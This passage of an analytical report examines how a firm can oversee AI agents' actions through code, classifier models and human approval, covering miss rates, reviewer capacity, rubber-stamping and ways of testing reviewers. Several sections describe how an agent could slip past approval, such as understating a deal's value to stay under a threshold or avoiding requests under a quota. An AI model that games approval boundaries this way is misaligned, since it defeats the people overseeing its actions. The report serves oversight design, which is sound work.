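Miss rates depend heavily on the cases in the test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which the model missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand summary of an independent test of 253 actions, in which the miss rate was 81.0% and the false-alarm rate was 19.8%. The testers had deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The distributor can't rely on any of these rates,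 so it would have to test the model on its own purchases and emails, including doubtful ones.

The share of actions that a model approves doesn't show how often it is wrong. OpenAI says that its automatic reviewer approves around 99% of the Codex actions it examines. The reviewer could be doing very well or very badly, depending on how many of those actions users would have refused.

### What the separate model should see

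In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The distributor could easily have the same problem. An officer who tells an agent to cut packaging costs hasn't agreed to drop the main packaging supplier. Anthropic instructs its model to treat whatever an agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Officers can also state how much the agent may spend and which contracts it may end, because code can check such limits.

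The two developers disagree about how much the separate model should read. Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the agent's proposed and earlier actions. It leaves out the documents the agent has read, and it leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the model into approving something. Adding both made the model less accurate on Anthropic's overeager cases. Showing the model only the agent's actions produced the fewest misses, but the model then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. OpenAI typically shows its reviewer the agent's visible updates and the results of the agent's actions, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

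The distributor can't copy Anthropic exactly, because nobody can judge a contract without reading it. It could have one model extract a few facts from the original document, such as the length of the contract, the maximum liability and whether the deal is exclusive. Code would then compare those facts with the table. The model could still misread a clause, but an officer could check the extracted facts much faster than a general verdict that the contract is "routine".

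### Whether people sort actions better

A person can judge purposes and knows things about the firm that nobody has written down. But even with enough time, the officers may not be better than a model at spotting danger in a long series of ordinary requests. In the experiment with clearly dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a programming study and replaced one request shown to each tester with such a command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the model caught 89%.

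That gap probably overstates the model's advantage. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic also found that 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatic ones involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But it looked only at sessions its safety systems had already flagged, and different kinds of user may have chosen each method.

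Even so, the results are a good reason for the distributor to keep officers for the doubtful cases that code and a separate model can't settle, rather than use them as its main sorters. Anthropic says its automatic system isn't a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### When the agent values its own transaction

Code can apply the $10,000 threshold only if it has an amount to read. Suppose an agent trades 40 returned heaters for a year of lorry repairs. It can go ahead immediately if it values the deal at $9,000, but at $11,000 it has to wait for an officer, who may refuse. An honest estimate could fall anywhere in that range, so the agent can avoid approval without stating anything clearly false.

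OpenAI acknowledges this conflict of interest in its own agents. In a passage quoted by Claw Times, it says that optimising an agent to complete tasks creates "pressure to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle". As with splitting, training could teach an agent to give low estimates even if it has no plan to avoid review.

The best remedy is to take the valuation away from the agent. The harness could look up what the distributor last charged for returned heaters. At $350 each, the 40 heaters are worth $14,000, and the trade needs approval. When the records contain no price, a separate model could estimate one without seeing the agent's figure or the threshold. If several estimates are available, the harness should use the highest.

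A professional valuer is rarely worth hiring for a deal this small. The valuer might charge $400 to establish whether the deal is worth more than $10,000, but an officer can review the deal itself for $25. An outside valuation makes more sense for deals near $500,000, where the result determines whether one officer or two must approve.

The officers also have to sample actions that no one referred to them. If they examine 300 of these at random and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% should have been referred, but with 40,000 actions a day, that could still mean almost 400 missed referrals daily. They would learn more by concentrating on likely mistakes, such as deals that an agent valued at between $5,000 and $10,000 or actions that the separate model nearly blocked. A small random sample is still useful for finding problems that nobody expected.

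When an action's classification is in doubt, it should go to the higher tier. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a sequence that does this automatically. The system blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, allows anything on a list of safe ones, and sends everything else to a person. If the distributor gave its agents a new tool and forgot to classify it, every use of that tool would need approval.

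This default can create unnecessary work. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones take a lot of work to maintain. Agents may also refer too many decisions if the firm penalises them only for failing to ask. When the same doubtful case keeps coming up, the officers should settle it once and propose a new table entry, so that code can apply their answer next time.

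## Matching the rule to the reviews people can do

Sending doubtful cases to a higher tier makes the invented distributor's rule safer, but each one takes up an officer's time. Before the owners adopt their table of tiers, they should work out how many reviews it will create and how many the officers can do:

reviews needed = actions × share of actions that trigger a review

capacity = officers × minutes each has / minutes per review

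For the distributor, capacity is 8 × 240 / 10 = 192 reviews a day, so the rule can cover at most 0.48% of the agents' actions. An approval by two officers uses two reviews, and if two officers are away, capacity falls to 144.

The owners know all of these numbers except the share of actions that will trigger a review.

### How many actions can't be undone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a rare estimate of how often AI agents take irreversible actions. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls from the service other firms use to build agents on its Claude models. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude read each call in context and judged how risky it was, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo it.

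Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. The 73% is an upper bound, because Anthropic's manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none.

People were less involved in harder work. They had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

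Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

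Anthropic acknowledges more ordinary explanations too. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some new users may have approved each step only because they hadn't changed the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Watching is also a poor substitute for approval when an action can't be undone.

The 0.8% figure is limited because it comes from one developer's customers and relies on a model's labels. Anthropic examined each call in isolation, so it couldn't see whether a series of harmless calls added up to something serious, and it couldn't always distinguish real work from tests. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where agents make many small edits that are easy to undo. A firm whose agents mostly write to customers and pay suppliers probably has a higher share.

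### From 320 requests to 80

If the distributor's share were also 0.8%, and its owners required approval for every irreversible action, the officers would receive 320 requests a day. They would need 53 hours to review them but have only 32 hours available.

A test based on money is much cheaper. In the earlier example, 20 payments a day exceeded $10,000. Suppose standing approvals cover half of these, and that among the remaining payments, halving the threshold doubles the number above it. The number of payments a day above a threshold of T dollars is then about

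100,000 / T

A $10,000 threshold adds 10 reviews a day and a $1,000 threshold adds 100, which is still less than a third of 320. The owners can also predict this workload from last year's payment log, but nobody has a log of which actions were irreversible.

The irreversibility test needs narrowing. Suppose 250 of the 320 actions are routine messages, such as delivery confirmations, in which only the name, order number and date change. An officer can give each template a standing approval, and the harness can check that the rest of the text matches the template. The approval should also limit the number of recipients, or an agent could send an approved cancellation notice to 5,000 customers who hadn't cancelled.

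That leaves 70 irreversible actions. If these include the contract signatures, dismissals and everything else in the table of tiers, adding the 10 payments makes 80 reviews a day.

### How waiting time grows

At 80 reviews a day, the officers are using 42% of their capacity. An owner might see the other 58% as waste, but requests arrive unevenly, and a nearly full queue has no room to absorb a busy hour. In the simplest queueing model, one officer has their own queue, requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length. The average wait before a review begins is

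wait = load / (1 − load) × average length of a review

where load is the share of capacity in use.

| Load | Reviews a day | Average wait in review-times | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 80 | 0.7 | 7 minutes |
| 83% | 160 | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 90% | 173 | 9 | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 182 | 19 | Over 3 hours |

The last five percentage points more than double the wait, although they add only nine reviews.

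The firm can shorten these waits by having all eight officers draw from one queue. In the same model, this cuts the average wait at 90% load to about nine minutes, because a request waits only when all eight officers are busy. The wait still climbs steeply as the load approaches 100%, and sharing helps less when only certain officers can judge a request. Neither version of the model includes agents that all finish their month-end work in the same minute, or requests that arrive at night.

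Above 100%, the queue keeps growing, so no average exists. With 320 requests a day, the officers would fall behind by 128 each day. Under the distributor's rule, unanswered requests don't go ahead, so 40% of all requests would lapse unread unless the officers examined each one less carefully to keep up.

The table also shows why the owners shouldn't use up spare capacity just because they have it. Lowering the payment threshold to $1,000 would bring the total to 170 reviews a day, which is within capacity, but the average wait in the single-officer model would rise from 7 minutes to 77. Most of the extra reviews would cover payments that, on the earlier figures, aren't worth reviewing even when the officers have time.

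### How fast agents outgrow their reviewers

If the distributor's agents double their activity and the mix of actions stays the same, the officers will have 160 reviews a day. A second doubling would bring 320. Demand passes 192 reviews a day once activity exceeds 2.4 times its present level.

Software firms have already grown faster than this. GitHub, the website where most programmers store their code, recorded roughly a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 weekly average, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At the same pace, the distributor's agents would exceed the officers' capacity in about four months. The distributor's orders and contracts would probably grow more slowly, though, because commits take little effort to make.

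*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of what happens next. It covers a software company with several hundred engineers, where the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

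The volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on 21% of changes, down from about 39%, while the share they approved without a comment stayed at around half.

Because volume tripled, the number of changes that received a written comment rose by roughly two-thirds even though the percentage fell. The number of reviewers rose by nearly as much. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the increase in volume, but silently approved roughly twice as many. So the company got a larger number of careful reviews mainly by adding reviewers, and the extra load on each person produced approvals without comment.

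The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. But many defects don't lead to a reversal, and He and colleagues studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI, so their results rule out only a sudden collapse in quality.

Other studies suggest that this company was not unusual in leaving work unreviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source developers closed most AI-assisted changes without an explicit review.

 

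*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public code from AI developers, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For people who run whole fleets of agents, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%.

AI-written work may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. If the distributor's reviews took 11.8% longer, its capacity would drop from 192 to 172. But a study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, so the owners should time their own officers' reviews.

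Anthropic's internal figures show how little of a very large operation people can look at. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 the company had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system checked the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those transcripts went to people each week.

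If 0.8% of a billion decisions each needed ten minutes of human review, the company would need nearly 17,000 officers working the distributor's hours. Reviewing the 50 transcripts is feasible, but people read them after the agents have acted, so this review checks the monitor and doesn't replace approval.

### What the reviews cost

The consultancy McKinsey estimates in *Where AI agents pay off* that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the costs that vary with use for an AI customer-service agent at a bank, while the model's processing makes up 20% to 25%. McKinsey gives no method for the estimate, and the split would be different for an agent that writes code, which uses far more processing.

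The distributor's 80 daily reviews cost $2,000 a day, or $500,000 over a year of 250 working days. Doing 320 reviews a day would cost $2 million a year, a fifth of the distributor's pre-tax profit. McKinsey advises firms to redesign their work so that fewer cases need a person, and the message templates do this.

### When requests exceed capacity

Suppose activity has doubled twice, and the officers receive 320 requests a day, 40 for payments and 280 for other actions. The owners want to cut the load to about 80% of capacity, or 154 reviews.

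Raising the payment threshold is the easiest change and achieves very little. At $40,000, the number of payments needing approval falls from 40 back to 10, but the total number of decisions needing approval is still 290. Even if no payments needed approval, 280 other decisions would.

Sampling can reduce the number of reviews further. If the officers examined 154 requests at random and let the rest through, more than half of the bad actions would go ahead unseen. That is unacceptable for a merger or a dismissal, so sampling makes more sense within a group of low-stakes actions. Suppose 200 of the requests are individual replies to customers' complaints. The officers could check 30 of these before they go out and release the other 170, for a total of 150 reviews. Any reply that offers a large sum or admits a defect should still wait for an officer.

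The officers could also approve plans instead of separate steps. People who work with programming agents already divide decisions in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, or 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. These figures rely on a model's labelling of the sessions. They also describe people's habits, so they don't show that approving a plan catches as many mistakes as approving each step.

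The saving also depends on whether the serious actions fall in the same plans. The original 40,000 actions, of which 320 were irreversible, could be grouped into 4,000 plans of ten. If all the irreversible actions were in 32 plans, the officers could spend half an hour on each and finish in 16 hours. But if the irreversible actions were scattered at random, about 309 plans would contain at least one, and the officers would save almost nothing. Plan approval therefore suits jobs such as fitting out a warehouse, where one plan can cover 40 orders. A new supplier or a higher amount would need fresh approval, as it would for a single order.

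Hiring is more predictable. The distributor would need 17 officers to handle 320 requests at about 80% load, nine more than it has. The nine new officers would cost $1.35 million a year. But they would have to learn the business before they could judge its decisions, and the next doubling of requests would require 17 more officers.

Finally, the owners can slow the agents down. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose how independently an agent works, regardless of its capabilities. A firm can also choose how much work to give it. To keep requests at 154 a day, the distributor would have to limit its agents to about 77,000 actions a day instead of 160,000. Hiring the nine officers would cost about 6.5 cents for each of the 83,000 extra actions, so slowing the agents down is cheaper only if each of those actions earns less than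 that.

Slowing down takes effect immediately, while hiring takes months. The harness could stop agents from starting new tasks whenever the queue passes a set length. It should limit tasks rather than approval requests, because an agent with a quota of requests would have a reason to avoid asking.

Using AI to help the officers is a limited solution. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a quarter of developers used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention, but the results did not support the idea that AI-assisted review removes the difficulty of handling more AI-written code.

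### Whether capacity should set the threshold

Some people think risk alone should determine which decisions need approval. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues that oversight should follow factors such as value at risk, reversibility and the effect on customers. A checkpoint may be necessary for accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. On this view, a firm's thresholds should determine how much review capacity it needs, rather than the reverse. Otherwise, the distributor could dismiss four of its officers, leaving it able to do only 96 reviews a day, and raise its thresholds to match, although none of its decisions would have become safer.

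The opposing argument is that a rule can't produce reviews that nobody has time to do. If the distributor demands 320 reviews from people who can do 192, it will get delays or approvals without examination, much as silent approvals increased at the company in He and colleagues' study. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. Anthropic goes further and argues that requiring approval for every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from lighter requirements, but the distributor's shortfall supports its objection to requiring approval for everything.

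Both sides are partly right, because the cost of a review depends on what else is waiting. On the earlier fraud figures, an officer who notices every bad payment prevents an average loss of $180 by reviewing a $12,000 payment and about $11 by reviewing a $5,000 one. When officers have spare time, reviewing the smaller payment costs $25, so the firm loses about $14. When the queue is full and that review displaces the review of a $12,000 payment, the firm loses about $169. Limited capacity is therefore a good reason to drop the least valuable reviews.

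A shortage of reviewers is a bad reason to drop approval for decisions that could injure someone, give agents new powers or change who controls the firm. The owners should base the approval rule for those decisions on the risk. If reviewers can't keep up, the agents should take on less work until the firm has hired more people or found a safe way to need fewer reviews. The owners could still require approval for fewer of the other decisions, but they should first write down how much more they expect to lose.

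## Checking that approval is a real decision

The distributor's officers have time for 80 proper reviews a day, but they may not use it. An officer can click "approve" after two seconds, and the harness will release the payment just as it would after a ten-minute review. Approving without examining is called rubber-stamping. People do it when they receive too many requests, when they see so few bad ones that they stop expecting any, and when they trust a system because it is usually right. These causes need different remedies, so the owners should find out which one applies.

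### Too many requests

Hospitals have a long record of this problem. When a doctor enters a prescription, software may warn that two drugs interact or that the patient has an allergy. The doctor can then change the prescription or override the alert. An override is a lot like an approval at the distributor, because in both cases a person lets an action go ahead after software has flagged it for review.

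In a 2006 review of 17 papers, van der Sijs and co-authors found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of most kinds of drug-safety alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found a similar range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found an average override rate of 90% for drug-interaction alerts.

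The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who receive many useless alerts stop reading the important ones too. In one survey, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding drug interaction alerts without checking them. But Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report that researchers still have no clear criteria for identifying alert fatigue. Van der Sijs and co-authors also compared the few studies they had and found no clear sign that hospitals with more alerts had higher override rates.

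Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York, who received over 1.2 million reminders about care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. For each extra reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any one of them. So if clinicians with three reminders per visit accepted 20%, those with four would accept about 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points.

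The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months. This suggests that uninformative requests do more damage than a busy schedule. However, Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians without changing anyone's reminders, so other differences between the clinicians may explain part of the result.

For the distributor, the finding about repeats is a good argument for standing approvals. An officer who receives the packaging supplier's invoice every working day will probably stop reading it, and may then skim the next request as well.

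### When bad requests are rare

Reducing the number of requests doesn't help much if nearly all of the remaining ones are harmless. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for targets in images somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Six of the distributor's 400 larger monthly payments, or 1.5%, are bad. If its officers behaved like these searchers, they would miss nearly two of the six.

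Wolfe and colleagues thought that people who keep answering "nothing there" learn to give up the search sooner. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults and got a similar result, with misses rising from 10% to 31% as targets became rare. But the half of the participants who could press a key to correct their previous answer missed only 10% of the rare targets. Many of the errors had come from people who noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key.

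Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the rarity of targets explains errors in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and an earlier study had found no significant effect. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare. They list remedies that failed to remove the effect, such as forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

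The distributor's officers read documents for ten minutes instead of scanning an image for a few seconds, so the effect on them could be much smaller. Still, an easy precaution based on the correction key would be for the harness to hold every approved payment for five minutes so that the officer can withdraw the approval.

Standing approvals also help here. If they halve the 400 monthly requests without letting any bad payments through, the share of bad requests doubles to 3%, which is still low. Even when 10% of the images contained a target, Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed 19% of the targets if they couldn't correct their answers.

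### Trusting an agent that is usually right

People with automation bias may not look at the evidence because the machine raised no concern, or may look at it and believe the machine anyway. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

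As an agent improves, its reviewers can get worse at catching its mistakes, because the mistakes become rarer and trusting the agent becomes more reasonable. If an agent goes from making 20 bad requests a month to 2, but its reviewers go from catching 80% of them to 20%, the number of bad requests approved each month falls only from 4 to 1.6.

The largest published figures on approving AI agents' actions come from Anthropic's Claude Code. Users accepted 93% of its permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier account and 97% in its August 2026 report. But they rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, so the form of the request seems to matter. People often reject a plan because they want something different, though, and most single commands are probably harmless, so comparing these rates isn't a fair way to judge how carefully users review each kind of request.

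Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands gives more direct evidence. Testers caught 13.6% of the commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Given the earlier fraud figures, reviewing a $10,000 payment covers its cost only if the officer catches at least one in six bad payments (about 17%). Officers who performed like the testers would barely reach that rate at the start of a session and fall far below it later. Real officers have more to lose than the testers did, so they may do better, but the distributor needs to measure their performance before relying on it.

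People who tire of approval prompts also switch them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had turned off Claude Code's permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The distributor's officers shouldn't have a "don't ask again" button, because each click would create a standing approval with no ceiling.

To find out which cause is responsible, the distributor could plant similar fake invoices under different conditions. It could give some officers half their usual queue, give others a queue with many bad requests, and hide the agent's explanation from the rest. If hiding the explanation improves detection the most, the officers probably trust the agent too much. With only eight officers, the owners would have to rotate them through all the conditions for several months to get reliable results.

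### When the organisation only wants a signature

Sometimes an employer sets up the work so that even an attentive reviewer couldn't examine each case. In many American states, a lender that wants to repossess a home must go to court with a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the debt. In 2010, it emerged that employees of several large mortgage companies were signing these statements in bulk, a practice known as robo-signing. One of them, Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed roughly 10,000 documents a month. Even if he did nothing else, that left him about a minute for each.

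The banks described the errors as mostly procedural, and they were partly right. Federal regulators sampled about 2,800 files and reported in 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. But the regulators also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy. A careful signer might have stopped those. In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

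The health insurer Cigna faced a similar accusation. In many states, a doctor has to review a claim before an insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's software flagged claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and that its doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

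Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process speeds up payment for common, low-cost services and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. That is a fair distinction, although a patient can still end up with the bill. Cigna could also argue that comparing two codes doesn't require a doctor. If so, it would make more sense for a doctor to examine the list of mismatches carefully once, like the distributor's officers approving a scoring method, and for Cigna to admit that software makes the individual decisions.

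Training Cigna's doctors to concentrate wouldn't have solved this problem. Before blaming any officer, the distributor's owners should check for the same problem by dividing the hours its officers worked by the number of decisions they made.

### Why the approval rate proves little

It is tempting to judge reviewers by how much they approve. If 99 of every 100 requests are sound, however, a careful reviewer will also approve about 99. More exactly,

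approval rate = 1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of requests that are bad, d is the share of bad requests that the reviewer refuses, and f is the share of good requests that the reviewer refuses. The table applies this to four imaginary officers, who each review 400 payments of which six are bad.

| Officer | Bad payments refused | Good payments refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
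| Catches every bad payment | 6 | 0 | 98.5% |
| Catches half of them | 3 | 0 | 99.25% |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses six payments at random | Usually 0 | Usually 6 | 98.5% |

The best officer has the same approval rate as the one who refuses at random. The rate for an officer who reads nothing differs from the best officer's by only one and a half percentage points.

The hospital studies show the same difficulty with real decisions. In one study that van der Sijs and co-authors reviewed, experts agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode interaction alerts most often, and its assessors judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, an unreviewed preprint by O'Sullivan,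 Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), covers studies in which the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3% to over 90%. A high override rate can therefore mean poor alerts, careless doctors or both.

Anthropic's 97% also doesn't show how many of the accepted commands users would have refused if they had read them. The FSB's advice to investigate reviewers who approve everything is still sensible, as long as the investigator tests them before assuming they did anything wrong.

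### Testing the reviewers

The most direct test is to plant bad requests and count how many the officers refuse. Airports already do this with software that inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag, then immediately notifies the screener that it was a test. In the American programme, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

The distributor could plant ten bad requests per officer each month, and the harness would make sure approving one had no effect. These 80 tests would add about 5% to the officers' work and cost $2,000 a month. If the officers caught 64 of them, their true detection rate would probably be between 70% and 87%. Each officer's own rate would be much less certain, since catching eight out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

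Planted cases may also improve detection by making bad requests less rare. Becker and colleagues found that 102 students searching for a letter T among Ls spotted more of the real targets when the researchers planted extra ones. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind planted more often. So if every planted request at the distributor has an altered bank account, its officers may get better at noticing altered accounts but not fake suppliers.

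Other studies also suggest caution about planted requests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets, the only one of Wolfe's seven remedies that worked, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases didn't detect more cancers than having two people read each scan. The owners should use planted requests mostly for measurement and not count on them to improve reviews.

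Reading time is easier to measure. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 3,000-word contract takes them more than 12 minutes. An officer who approves it after 40 seconds has not read it. But a long review doesn't prove that the officer read the contract, because they may have left it open while doing something else. An experienced officer may also need to read only the liability clause, so a short review can be adequate. The harness should therefore use reading time only to flag impossibly fast approvals, like the 20-second checks that Israeli officers reportedly gave some targets.

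The distributor could also give the same request to two officers who don't know each other's answers. Here it shouldn't use the simple percentage of agreement, because two officers who approve everything unread agree every time. Researchers instead use a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

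Suppose two officers each refuse eight of the same 400 payments, and six of those refusals are for the same payments. They agree on 396 payments, or 99%. If each had refused eight at random, they would still be expected to agree on 96.08%, and kappa would be close to zero. Their actual kappa is 0.0292 / 0.0392, or about 0.74. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the experts who judged doctors' overrides had kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, which shows that people can judge such cases consistently when they take time over them. High agreement doesn't show that the decisions are accurate, though, because two officers who both rely on the agent's summary will miss the same fraud.

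Finally, the owners could count how often officers change a request, such as by lowering a quantity or asking for a second quote. This captures useful work that the approval rate misses, because an officer may approve an order only after improving it. But it is also the easiest measure to game. If the owners expected changes to 5% of requests, an officer could reach that by rewording delivery notes. The number will also fall when the agents improve, even if the officers are just as careful.

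None of these measures is enough alone, and an officer who knows that only one counts will try to score well on that one. Planted cases should carry the most weight because they are the only measure here that compares the officer's answer with a known correct one.

### What might help

The evidence on useless alerts supports sending fewer requests, but this remedy has limits. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* reports that override rates stayed high even after hospitals had cut the number of alerts considerably. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) found in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* that switching off the alerts doctors usually override can also be risky, because doctors differed in what they knew and only some departments routinely monitored patients for a given problem. At the distributor, an alert that is useless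 to an officer who has bought shelving for ten years may be the only protection when a new colleague takes over.

A hospital can instead make some alerts harder to ignore. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. The levels covered different kinds of error, and mandatory alerts may have been harder to bypass, so the 97% doesn't show that doctors read them more carefully. More than 50,000 reminders changed only 517 prescriptions, so the distributor should probably log such minor matters for a later audit instead of showing them to an officer.

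Many people write very little when they must give a reason for each approval, so the requirement may not make them stop and think. AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011) summarises a study in which 53% of prescribers gave no clinical justification for overriding critical alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common reasons such as "will monitor" revealed little about why doctors overrode an alert. The distributor could ask for a specific fact instead, such as the contract's maximum liability, which the harness can compare with the document. An officer who types the wrong figure probably hasn't read the contract. The check works only if the agent's summary doesn't already contain the answer.

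The case for rotating officers between types of request rests mostly on common sense. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that long runs of similar prompts are harmful, but the distributor's officers would each do only ten reviews a day. Rotation could stop an officer from growing too used to one agent or supplier, but it would waste knowledge, because an officer who has handled a supplier for three years is most likely to notice that an invoice looks wrong.

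For decisions that need two officers, the harness could also show the officers the strongest case against the request. A separate model would read the original documents and write a few sentences explaining why the officers should refuse. This might counter automation bias, since they would no longer see only the agent's side. The distributor should limit this to two-officer decisions because nearly every request is sound. If every request came with an objection, almost all the objections would be wrong, and officers would learn to skip them as doctors skip useless alerts.

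Research on searches for rare targets gives another reason for modest hopes. People miss more targets when targets are rare. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that eliminated these extra misses by making people always pick the item that looked most like the target. The misses came back when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked really was the target. An officer may likewise look straight at the suspicious bank account and still decide that it is fine.

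### Whether approval makes a bad system look acceptable

Ben Green made a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that these policies create a false sense of security, because the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. When something goes wrong, that official may take the blame for a system someone else chose.

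This could easily happen at the distributor. Its owners might refuse to let an agent dismiss workers by itself but accept the same agent once an officer has to approve each dismissal. Suppose five of every 100 proposed dismissals are mistakes and the officers catch 14% of them, about the same share as Anthropic's testers. More than four of the five workers would still wrongly lose their jobs. The owners would have adopted a system they had good reason to reject, because of an approval step that barely changes what the system does.

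Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency went ahead.

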